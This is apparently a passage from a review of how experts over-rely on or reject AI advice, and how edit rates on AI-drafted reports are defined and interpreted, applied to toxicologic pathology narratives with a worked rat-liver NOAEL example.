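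Overall, the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis among up to three possibilities rose from 62% to 75% with the assistant. The gains were in the harder cases, and doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter of cases. Over-reliance could explain that loss, but the researchers ranked difficulty by how well unaided doctors did in the same trial. If those doctors happened to do well on a case, it would count as easy, and the assistant would look harmful there even if it wasn't. One author works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

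In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave some physicians wrong AI advice. According to Sánchez, all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model or ignore it. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the model's advice on three of the six cases.

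The physicians who received the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, they scored about 14 percentage points lower on average than those who received error-free advice, who averaged 84.9%. If those averages cover all six cases, the drop on the three with errors was probably larger. Training didn't make these physicians immune to faulty advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether training helped at all.

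Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The study had no randomised comparison, but it recorded each physician's own answer immediately before showing a language model's answer with passages from the sources the model cited. The physicians could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

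In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases (35%). This happened in 15 of the 23 cases in which the physician thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, but in only two of the other 25. The researchers did not vary the citations, so they cannot tell whether a citation persuaded the physician or whether a physician who was already persuaded judged it generously. The result is still a reason for caution about drafting systems that offer citations as a safeguard.

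### Experts also reject good advice

In the same studies, experts also often ignored the AI when it was right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians started with a wrong answer in 171 cases where the model was right, and they were still wrong in 61 of them (36%). In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists were still wrong in 324 of 797 such cases (41%).

Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Fifty physicians, some with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials in which physicians improved with a language model but did not reliably outperform the model alone.

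Experts accept correct AI advice more often than wrong advice, but they do not reliably tell the two apart. Automation bias is therefore too simple a description of what they do.

### Why the rates differ so widely

Much of the variation comes from the choice of denominator. The table shows the number of correct judgements that experts abandoned for wrong AI advice, divided by three different denominators.

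| Study | Share of all assisted judgements | Share of judgements with wrong AI advice | Share of those where the expert had been right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 of 560 (7%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| PulmoFoundation trial | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 of 736 (2%) | 17 of 92 (18%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

In the first column, the PulmoFoundation rate is about a tenth of Chanda and colleagues', but in the last column both rates are 35%. About half of the tenfold difference arises because the AI was wrong in 2.3% of judgements in the PulmoFoundation study, compared with 12.5% in Chanda and colleagues'. Most of the rest arises because the PulmoFoundation pathologists had usually been wrong themselves when the AI was wrong, so they had few correct diagnoses to give up. The match at 35% is probably a coincidence,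 because with so few cases the true value of either rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

The table leaves out studies that count final agreement with the AI. Their figures are much higher (78% for the pathologists in the PulmoFoundation trial, 57% for the Spanish doctors) because they include mistakes the experts would have made anyway.

The difficulty of the case also matters. On the 120 readings where PulmoFoundation was wrong, the pathologists' unaided diagnoses were wrong 72% of the time, compared with 17% over all readings. The AI and the pathologists tended to fail on the same cases, so human review was weakest on the cases where the AI was wrong. If the same holds for toxicology narratives, a study pathologist will have most trouble with the passages the drafting system is most likely to get wrong. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, chose which mammograms would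 carry a wrong suggestion.

People also defer more to AI advice when it is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In the rat study, that would mean more deference on whether the drug caused the necrosis than on how many rats had it. The review also reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong AI output more often.

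The studies also differ in what participants had reason to believe about the AI. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with ten correct suggestions in a row. Chanda and colleagues did not tell physicians in advance that some of the model's answers would be wrong. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had been taught about AI's weaknesses. These differences could have affected the results, but none of the experiments varied trust while keeping the cases and errors the same, so they cannot show how much trust matters.

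### Are laboratory errors too frequent to be realistic?

Sánchez argues that the mammogram experiment cannot be used to estimate the effect in routine screening. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than a system in clinical use would have, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The same objection applies to the study by Qazi and colleagues, who put errors into half of the cases.

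The usual reply is that rare errors may be harder to notice. A pathologist who has reviewed 200 sound drafts has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, unlike a study participant who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes and soon has reason to be suspicious. Under Lijo's model, described above, the pathologist would be right to check less.

Both arguments can be correct, because they concern different quantities. Suppose 30% of drafts in an experiment contain an error and reviewers miss half of them. Then 15% of the final reports are wrong. If only 1% of drafts in practice contain an error but reviewers miss 80% of them, 0.8% of the final reports are wrong. The experiment would then overstate the share of wrong reports almost twentyfold, while also making reviewers look better at catching errors than they are in practice.

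Some evidence suggests that over-reliance persists when errors are rare or the consequences are real. The AI in the PulmoFoundation trial was wrong in only about one in 44 readings, but when it was wrong, pathologists gave up a third of the correct diagnoses they had made on their own. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

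These findings show that over-reliance also occurs outside the laboratory. They do not show that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, because none of these studies changed the error rate while keeping everything else the same.

### Applying the results to toxicology

There appears to be no experiment of this kind with toxicologic pathologists, so any estimate of their rate has to come from studies of other experts doing other tasks.

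The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study and in the PulmoFoundation trial had to judge each image afresh after a gap of weeks. A study pathologist, however, has a written record of every finding and can settle many questions by looking at a table. This should make it easier to avoid following a wrong draft, at least for counts and grades.

On the other hand, participants in the experiments saw one question and one suggested answer, so they knew exactly what they had to decide. Those who had just typed in a different answer could hardly accept the suggestion without weighing it against their own. In a narrative, the wrong sentence about necrosis appears among correct sentences about the same liver, and nothing marks it as the one that needs a decision. A pathologist could accept it without weighing it against their own finding.

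It is not known which of these differences matters more. If the 35% rate from the two studies applied here, about one pathologist in three would sign the faulty paragraph despite having recorded the two rats correctly. That figure is reasonable for planning a test, but not good enough to replace one.

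## How edit rates are defined and what values have been observed

The experiments above depend on researchers who know the right answer. An edit rate is much easier to measure, because a laboratory needs only the AI's draft and the signed report, but the result depends heavily on what the laboratory counts. When a pathologist changes the NOAEL in the rat study's draft from 30 to 10, the edit rate is 20% by sentences, 1.4% by words and 0.2% by characters.

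### Passages, words and characters

The simplest way to calculate the edit rate is to divide the draft into passages, usually sentences, and find the percentage that the reviewer changed or deleted. The remaining percentage, which reaches the signed report as the AI wrote it, is acceptance without change. New sentences need a separate count because they don't belong to any passage of the draft. If a draft leaves out a finding and the pathologist's only change is to add it in a new sentence, the edit rate is 0% despite this correction.

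Word counts are finer. Software lines up the two texts and finds the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn the draft into the final version. This number is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. Dividing it by the length of the draft gives a rate:

word-level edit rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the draft

The rate can exceed 100% if the reviewer adds a lot of text. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, avoided this by dividing by the length of the longer version, and counted characters instead of words. Another option is to measure the share of the draft's words that still appear, in the same order, in the final version. This measure leaves out everything the reviewer added.

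The faulty paragraph in the rat study has five sentences, 72 words (counting "mg/kg/day" and each hyphenated term as one word) and about 470 characters. Changing 30 to 10 alters one sentence, one word and one character, which gives the three rates above. All three are correct, but "an edit rate of 1.4%" means little to a reader who doesn't know the unit.

### A correction and a rewrite

A full correction also has to restore the finding of necrosis in two rats at 30 mg/kg/day. Correcting the necrosis sentence takes at least four substitutions and six insertions, and correcting the NOAEL takes one more substitution. That makes 11 edits, or 15% of the draft's 72 words.

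Now suppose that another pathologist receives the same faulty draft, dislikes its wording and misses the error. The signed paragraph reads:

> Treatment-related microscopic changes occurred only in the liver. Minimal to mild hepatocellular hypertrophy was present in 4 of 10 males at 30 mg/kg/day and 9 of 10 at 100 mg/kg/day, and is consistent with an adaptive response. Minimal single-cell necrosis, an adverse change, was present only at 100 mg/kg/day, in 5 of 10 males. No treatment-related changes were present at 10 mg/kg/day. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) for males in this study is therefore 30 mg/kg/day.

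"Hepatocellular hypertrophy" is the technical term for liver-cell enlargement, so the rewritten paragraph has the same meaning as the draft. The rewrite took 11 substitutions, six insertions and one deletion. The counts in the table exclude punctuation.

| Measure | Correction of the error | Rewrite that keeps the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences changed | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Sentences accepted without change | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
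| Edit distance in words | 11 | 18 |
| Word-level edit rate | 15% | 25% |
| Draft words surviving | 67 of 72 (93%) | 60 of 72 (83%) |
| Sentences with a substantive edit | 2 | 0 |

The rewrite is the heavier edit by every measure except the last, yet it leaves the NOAEL three times too high. In a full report, the correction would be hard to detect from the edit rate. If the narrative had 1,500 words and the pathologist changed nothing else, the 11 edits would come to 0.7%.

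### Scores for overlap and meaning

Some similarity scores are even less sensitive to a correction like this one. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the reports that security analysts finally filed. Its "draft reuse" score compares the sets of distinct words in the two texts, ignoring order, and reaches 100% whenever one text contains every word of the other. With punctuation ignored, the corrected rat paragraph would score 100%, because the pathologist removed "only" from the necrosis sentence and "30" from the conclusion, but both still appear elsewhere in the paragraph.

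The low end of the scale is also misleading. When analysts discarded the draft and wrote their own report, the median score was still 51%, because both texts named the same computers and addresses.

Other scores are meant to measure changes in meaning. Small and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated how much the numbers changed when doctors edited the text. The AI drafts changed by 31.5% in characters but only 2.4% on this measure. The 2.4% is not the share of facts that changed. The method rates texts on similar subjects as close in meaning, so two paragraphs about the same rats with different NOAELs would probably count as nearly identical.

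*Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* (Tavolara, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of standard overlap measures. Adding or removing a "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but hardly changes how much two texts overlap.

### Telling substance from style

The most useful row of the table separates substantive edits, which alter a fact, number, grade or interpretation, from style edits, which alter only wording. Somebody has to sort the edits, because a simple word count doesn't distinguish the two types.

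*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines edits to 200 clinic notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. Software aligned each draft with the final note and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The researchers grouped these into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of sentences that fully contained a change. Coders need this context because someone who sees only that 10 replaced 30 can't tell whether the number is a dose, a count or a NOAEL.

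Eight coders then labelled each unit with one or more of 11 codes. Changes to tests and procedures appeared in 40% of the units, changes to symptoms in 30%, to medication in 27%, to terminology in about 12%, and to language and style in 7%. Every note in the sample had edits, so the study doesn't measure how often clinicians edit.

The balance between types of edits can be very different elsewhere. *MacAma*, a paper on an AI system for combining the results of medical studies, classifies the edits to one AI-drafted manuscript as 65% grammar and prose, 25% logic and 10% factual corrections. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a standard fraction of its total edit rate was substantive.

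Edits to expressions of certainty fall on the border between style and substance. Guo and colleagues classified a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as language and style. In a toxicology report, it should count as substantive because it alters the interpretation. A lesion "possibly" related to treatment may be treated differently from a clearly related one when the NOAEL is set. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of AI-drafted notes, they added hedging more often than they removed it. If pathologists do the same, a laboratory that counted hedges as style would miss a consistent shift in how they interpret the AI's findings.

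A substantive edit can also introduce an error, for example if a pathologist changes a correct NOAEL of 10 to 30. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the clinicians' changes were right.

### Checking the classification

Two people who sort the same edits will disagree about some of them, and they will agree about others by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

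Suppose two pathologists sort the same 100 edits, each calling 80 style and 20 substantive, and they agree on 90. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues' coders reached an average agreement of only 0.57, even after several rounds of practice, while Banstola and colleagues' two coders reached 0.965. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. Many of Banstola and colleagues' codes recorded things anyone could see, such as whether a screenshot from the draft appeared in the final report. Deciding whether a new phrase changes a diagnosis takes more judgement, and a toxicology laboratory would face this harder task.

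A language model could sort the edits. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) includes instructions for a model that analyses doctors' edits to AI-drafted hospital discharge summaries. The model receives the draft, the final text and the patient's earlier notes, and must list and describe each edit separately. The instructions include a warning that an edit may be purely stylistic, introduce a new error or add something that the notes don't support. In toxicology, the summary tables and the pathologist's records for each animal would take the place of the notes. Without them, the model could detect a change to the NOAEL but couldn't check whether it was right.

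Two pathologists could check such a model by labelling a sample of edits without seeing its labels. Percentage agreement would be a poor test if most edits are stylistic. If only five of 100 edits are substantive, a model that labels every edit stylistic agrees with the pathologists 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0 and it misses all five substantive edits. The laboratory should therefore also report the share of substantive edits that the model identified.

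### Security reports: high reuse, different conclusions

The most detailed published figures come from computer security. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the security operations centre of a large university, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions. They built an AI system that collects the evidence on an alert and drafts the closing report. Six of the more experienced analysts chose to use it, on 108 alerts in total, and three of them handled 100 of those.

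Median draft reuse was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. They differ because analysts tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to change it substantially. Reuse was at least 95% in 59 tickets and below 75% in 28. An average describes few of these reviews well, so a laboratory would do better to publish the whole distribution.

Banstola and colleagues also read the reports to see what the analysts had changed. Analysts used the text verbatim in 35 tickets, used part of it in 63 and wrote their own in 10. In 20 of the 63, they removed only the recommended action and left the analysis unchanged. This was the most common kind of edit, and median reuse in these tickets was 97.9%.

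Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text in 91% of the 108 tickets, but they kept its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Median reuse was 94.2% when they struck out the recommendation and 97.2% when they kept it, so the score barely reflected whether an analyst had rejected the AI's advice. A NOAEL is like such a recommendation in that it is a short conclusion after a long description.

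The analysts were not always correcting mistakes. In seven tickets, the AI called the activity malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues judged only one of these a clear AI error and thought either label was defensible in the other six. They had no independent check of who was right.

### Clinic notes: large differences between reviewers

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors using AI drafts in ordinary practice changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes completely unedited. These figures cover only the 960 notes, out of 7,545, for which the software vendor supplied the measure.

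Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and the median was about four times as high in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) as in family practice. If study pathologists vary this much, a change in a laboratory's edit rate may only reflect a change in reviewers or in the mix of studies.

### AI-auditing reports: students with 12 minutes

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, found a much higher acceptance rate. They asked 71 students on a university course to look for failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe recommendations or invented product details. In one of two 12-minute sessions, AI tools suggested questions to ask, flagged possible failures and drafted a three- or four-sentence report on each conversation. The students submitted 150 of 160 reports (94%) without edits.

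The students were not experts, and their task of finding as many failures as possible gave them little reason to spend time on the text. One said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." Study pathologists sign their reports and have more at stake, so they might behave very differently.

The 94% also depends on the length of the reports, because Park and colleagues counted whole reports, and a short report has fewer places for a reviewer to make a change. If reviewers changed 2% of sentences at random, 92% of four-sentence reports would be unchanged, but only 13% of 100-sentence reports would be. The 94% therefore can't be compared with the share of sentences that a pathologist accepts in a long narrative.

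### Chronic-disease reports: few changes, no time saved

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.3%). They raised one minor concern and no critical safety issues.

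The 8.3% is based on the physicians' own records of how much they had changed (nothing, less than 10%, 10–30% or more than 30%), not on a comparison of the texts. The paper does not explain how these bands became a single percentage. The figure is a rough estimate and is not directly comparable to a word-level edit rate.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that reviewing a draft took about as long as writing a report by hand. They attribute this to physicians' responsibility for the result, which required them to verify everything, however good the draft was. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a low edit rate can occur even when physicians check the whole draft, but the evidence is thin. The conclusion about time rests on physicians' ratings of the effort saved, where 5 meant their usual practice. The average rating was 4.8, and the three physicians' own averages ranged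 from 4.0 to 5.4. The study did not separately measure how much of each draft they verified.

### Flow-cytometry reports: "perfect" drafts with false statements

Tavolara and colleagues' study is closer to a pathologist's work. Flow cytometry counts different types of cell in a blood sample. At the Mayo Clinic, a pathologist writes a short report interpreting 34 of these counts to describe a patient's immune system. The researchers trained a small language model on past reports and had one pathologist complete 20 cases with and without its drafts.

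The pathologist rated 17 of the 20 drafts perfect and the other three helpful, but noted minor hallucinations, meaning false statements of little importance, in seven drafts and a significant one in another. The pathologist also found significant omissions in two drafts. At least five of the drafts rated "perfect" must have contained false statements, even if all three "helpful" ones did too, so the rating evidently described how useful a draft was rather than whether every statement in it was true.

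The drafts cut the time per report by 29% on average, although three cases took longer. Tavolara and colleagues did not measure an edit rate, so it is unknown how many of the false statements the pathologist removed.

Pathologists also make statements that the data don't support. In a separate automated check of test reports by two pathologists with similar writing styles, 1.0% of their statements about cell types lacked support in the laboratory values, compared with 3.1% of those by the model used in the timing study. Without an error rate for human-written reports, a laboratory can't tell how much of its own error rate comes from the AI.

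### Edit rates need a human baseline

Reviewers also edit text written by people. Small and colleagues gave ten hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by AI and one by the patient's own doctors. The residents did not know which was which and had three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the characters in the AI summaries and 44.8% of those in the doctors' summaries. The 31.5% rate alone therefore doesn't show that the AI wrote poor drafts.

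Experienced physicians then compared the edited versions and found the AI-based summaries more complete but slightly more likely to contain false statements. On false statements, they preferred the version based on the doctors' text in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI-based version in 19, and saw no difference in the rest. The text that needed less editing was therefore not better in every respect.

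Serapio and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in radiology, according to Huang and colleagues. Radiologists changed an average of 12.3 words in AI-drafted conclusions, compared with 5.7 in the human baseline, and editing took about six seconds longer.

Edit rates also depend on reviewers' instructions and tasks. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, two nurses classified how much revision 188 AI-written texts for bladder cancer patients needed. Seven texts (3.7%) needed none, 52 needed major revision, and another seven needed a complete rewrite before use. The nurses initially disagreed on a quarter of the texts. Park and colleagues' students accepted 94% of their drafts, but this difference does not show that the nurses were more careful. The studies involved different AI models, types of text and readers,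 and the nurses' job was to look for necessary revisions.

### The wider evidence and the gap in toxicology

Huang and colleagues' systematic review shows that little of this evidence can be combined. They found 101 studies of AI-written reports in medical imaging, pathology and endoscopy published up to May 2026, excluding preprints. Five concerned pathology. They judged the risk of bias to be low in none of the studies, moderate in 15, high in 72 and serious in 14.

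In 66 of the studies, the AI wrote the report alone and people evaluated it afterwards. Clinicians worked with the AI's text during drafting in only 15 studies. Most of this research therefore concerns the quality of drafts rather than what reviewers do with them.

Huang and colleagues planned to pool results for any outcome that at least two studies had measured in compatible ways, but no outcome qualified, including edit distance and editing time. They rated the certainty of the evidence on workflow as very low. They ask researchers to specify whether they are counting patients, examinations, reports, reader-report pairs, or text segments, and to report errors, acceptance and editing together, since a high acceptance rate alone could hide missed findings.

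No edit rate appears to have been published for toxicology. Eser and colleagues came closest, but they scored the quality of AI drafts and did not count edits. Rajpoot and colleagues propose measuring the proportion of AI text left unedited, but they do not specify a unit. For the corrected rat paragraph, that proportion would be 60% counted by sentence and 93% counted by word, so two laboratories could make the same corrections to the same draft and publish very different results.

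## What an edit rate can and cannot prove

Rajpoot and colleagues' first measure of success is the share of AI text that pathologists accept without editing. That share would rise if the drafting system improved, but also if a pathologist signed every draft without reading it. The other suggested measures are time saved, how clear users find the AI's logic, the inconsistencies the system flags, and reviewers' trust in the output. None of them measures the errors left in the signed report. A pathologist who deferred to every draft would score well on acceptance and time, and probably on trust.

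Some medical researchers also read high acceptance as success. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which two physicians edited AI-written discharge summaries, and treats the share of AI text they kept as "a direct measure of clinical utility". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes nearly the opposite view of accepting output unchanged. Its *meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks through software's proposed rejections of low-scoring applicants. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as decisions the software made alone.

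In the ICO's example, the reader knows that the manager didn't weigh up the applications, but a laboratory with only an acceptance rate would have to infer how the pathologist worked.

### From few edits to little checking

To conclude that a pathologist who edits little has checked little, one needs three premises, and each can fail.

1. *The drafts contained errors to find.* Checking a correct passage leaves no trace in the text. Zhang and colleagues' physicians, for example, may have verified whole drafts and still changed little. A pathologist who has worked out a NOAEL of 10 and then reads "10" has nothing to change.
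2. *A pathologist who finds an error corrects it in the text.* They might instead tell the system what is wrong and ask for a new draft. If the laboratory then compares only the last draft with the signed report, the correction disappears from the edit rate.
3. *A pathologist who reads closely will at least tidy the wording.* Some people rarely do. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited AI-drafted notes. The 28 heaviest editors cut about eight times as many everyday terms, on average, as the 175 moderate ones, and four clinicians left their drafts essentially unchanged. Those four may have trusted the AI blindly or may simply have been content with its prose.

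*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. It excludes studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the person was right to agree.

### From few edits to good drafts

The more flattering conclusion, that few edits mean good drafts, has its own premises.

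1. *The reviewer noticed the errors.* This is the very thing in doubt, so an argument that assumes it can't also reassure anyone about over-reliance.
2. *Reviewers edit in response to the draft's quality, and not to their own taste or instructions.* This is partly true. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, gave 15 professional translators Czech texts from 13 machine translation systems and found that better systems drew fewer changes. But the translators also changed an existing human translation that the researchers had mixed in.
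3. *The quality that reduces editing is accuracy.* It could equally be fluency. In an experiment by Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, people edited scientific abstracts less when they found them more readable. The faulty rat paragraph reads as smoothly as the correct one.

Zouhar and colleagues' study also shows that the amount of editing depends on the reviewer's task. The researchers scored how similar each text was before and after editing, with 1 meaning no change. After translators edited the texts, one of the better machine translations scored 0.80 and the human translation scored 0.90. The researchers then gave the same unedited texts to a separate group of professional reviewers and told them to fix only true errors. The machine translation scored 0.92 and the human translation 0.87. Anyone judging the drafts by how little they were edited would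 have preferred the human translation after the first round and the machine translation after the second. The material was only 99 lines long, so the exact scores matter less than the change in ranking.

### One edit rate, two reviewers

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, says that appropriate reliance on an AI depends on how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. An edit rate mixes these two rates, which can be badly misleading, as a small model shows.

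Let e be the share of passages that contain a material error, d the detection rate, and s the chance that the reviewer makes a style edit to a passage, whether or not it contains an error. A passage survives unchanged only if the reviewer makes no style edit, which has probability 1 − s, and corrects no error in it, which has probability 1 − e·d. Therefore

edit rate = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − e·d)

The table applies this to two invented reviewers.

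| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a style edit (s) | 5% | 11.8% |
| Edit rate when 10% of passages contain an error | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Passages signed with an error | 1% | 8% |
| Edit rate when 2% of passages contain an error | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| Passages signed with an error | 0.2% | 1.6% |

With the poorer drafts, the two reviewers have the same edit rate, but in a narrative of 100 passages the careful reviewer leaves one error and the careless reviewer leaves eight. When the drafts improve, the careful reviewer's edit rate halves, although they are just as careful as before. The careless reviewer now edits almost twice as much as the careful one, so a manager who took edits as a sign of diligence would reprimand the careful reviewer.

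These numbers are not unusual. If 10% of passages contain an error and the edit rate is 13.6%, the detection rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A reviewer who catches no errors but makes style edits to 13.6% of passages would have that edit rate, and so would one who catches every error and makes style edits to about 4%. The doctors' edits to clinic notes described above show that real reviewers' editing habits vary by far more than that difference.

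The model treats style edits and corrections as independent, although someone who rewrites a sentence has to read it and may notice an error. It also doesn't cover omissions, which have to be counted separately because they don't belong to any passage.

### What follows when the error rate is known

A laboratory can prove something from the acceptance rate if it knows e from a source other than the reviewer's own edits, such as planted errors or an independent second reading. If a share U of passages reaches the signed report unchanged, then

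errors accepted unchanged ≥ U + e − 1

If ten of 100 passages contain a material error and a pathologist changes only three passages (U = 97%), at least seven faulty passages were left unchanged, even if all three changes were to faulty ones. The formula gives the same minimum, 0.97 + 0.10 − 1 = 0.07. The pathologist's detection rate was therefore at most 30%. These limits do not depend on any assumption about style, independence or motive.

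The bound works only when the reviewer changes fewer passages than contain errors. The careless reviewer in the table changed 13.6 passages in 100, which could have included all ten with errors, so the bound is negative and proves nothing.

Counting only substantive edits helps a great deal. The careless reviewer made substantive edits to just two passages in 100, so at least eight of the ten errors must have survived. If every substantive edit corrects a material error, the laboratory can go further and calculate the detection rate itself:

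d = share of passages with a substantive edit / e

For the careless reviewer this gives 2 / 10, or 20%, and for the careful one 9 / 10, or 90%.

The condition is hard to meet, however. *Editing with AI* (2025) examined 84 corrections that doctors made to AI-written answers to patients' questions. Only 27 addressed incorrect or ambiguous content. Doctors deleted redundant details in 63 and added missing or case-specific information in 43, and some corrections did more than one of these. Some additions may have fixed serious omissions, but many of the deletions probably fixed nothing a toxicologist would call a material error. If only a third of the careful reviewer's substantive edits corrected errors, the true detection rate would be 30%, but the formula would still give 90%.

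Edits that change a draft's substance don't always improve it, either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed and edited the output of an AI system that diagnoses patients and proposes treatment. Their edits improved the follow-up recommendations but did not reliably improve the diagnoses. It is therefore safer to treat the formula's result as an upper limit on the detection rate, which may be much lower.

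These calculations also depend on the value of e. If an audit finds errors in 20 of 200 passages, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 15%. At 6%, the minimum share of passages with missed errors in the 97% example falls from 7% to about 3%. The range would be wider if errors cluster in a few reports.

The auditors could also be wrong about what counts as an error. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. When their answers were scored against the labels in a public database, the AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and found 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which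 was not statistically significant. The students' decisions were the same in both analyses, so whether they seemed to over-rely on the AI depended on how the researchers treated the indeterminate images. The new graders often disagreed with each other, so their labels may not be better than the old ones.

In the rat study, auditors can look up the number of animals with necrosis in the pathologist's records, but they have to judge whether liver-cell enlargement is adverse when necrosis appears beside it. Two auditors could therefore arrive at different values of e for the same narrative. A laboratory could calculate the bound twice, once counting the disputed passages as errors and once not.

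### Comparisons that narrow the possibilities

A laboratory that doesn't know e, the share of draft passages with errors, can still compare pathologists' detection rates if it assigns studies to them at random. In the long run, each pathologist's drafts will contain about the same share of errors, so e cancels out of the comparison. A pathologist who corrects errors in 9% of passages has 4.5 times the detection rate of one who corrects errors in 2%, whether e is 10% or 15%. The laboratory has to assign the studies before anyone reads the slides, because a pathologist who receives a draft about animals someone else examined has no memory of the tissues to check it against.

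Even with random assignment, the total edit rate can't isolate over-reliance, because the pathologists' taste in prose still differs. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected machine translations of the same documents. Whether a passage stayed unedited depended significantly on the translator.

A study can also hold the reviewers constant and vary the drafts. In the data contamination study, the two physicians edited discharge summaries for the same 25 patient cases, each summarised by four successive generations of a model, without knowing which generation had written which text. Differences in how much they kept are therefore evidence about the drafts, but they can't distinguish a more accurate generation from one whose errors are harder to spot.

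Trends in the edit rate are useful if the drafting system and the mix of studies stay the same. Suppose the share of passages containing an error stays at 10%, while the share of those errors a pathologist catches falls from 90% to 50%. Corrections then fall from 9% of passages to 5%. Between two narratives of 100 passages each, a drop from nine corrections to five could easily be chance. Between two sets of ten such narratives, a drop from 90 to 50 is hard to explain by chance unless errors cluster heavily in a few reports. If the vendor updated the model in the meantime, the same drop might only mean that the drafts had improved.

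Comparing edits to hard passages with edits to routine ones also helps. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited AI-drafted notes most heavily in the assessment and plan, where they interpret the findings and decide what to do. A pathologist who freely edits the descriptions of tissue but hardly ever changes the sentences about adversity or the NOAEL shows the reverse pattern. That deserves a closer look, but it doesn't prove over-reliance, because those sentences might be correct.

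Where errors are concentrated, though, the lower bound can prove that some were missed. In the earlier example, each narrative has 100 sentences and one error, always among the five sentences that support the NOAEL. If a pathologist leaves 97% of all sentences unchanged over 40 narratives, the bound proves nothing at the overall error rate of 1%, because the 120 edited sentences could include all 40 errors. But if the pathologist also leaves 97% of the 200 NOAEL sentences unchanged, where the error rate is 20%, only six of those sentences were edited, and at least 34 of the 40 errors have reached signed reports.

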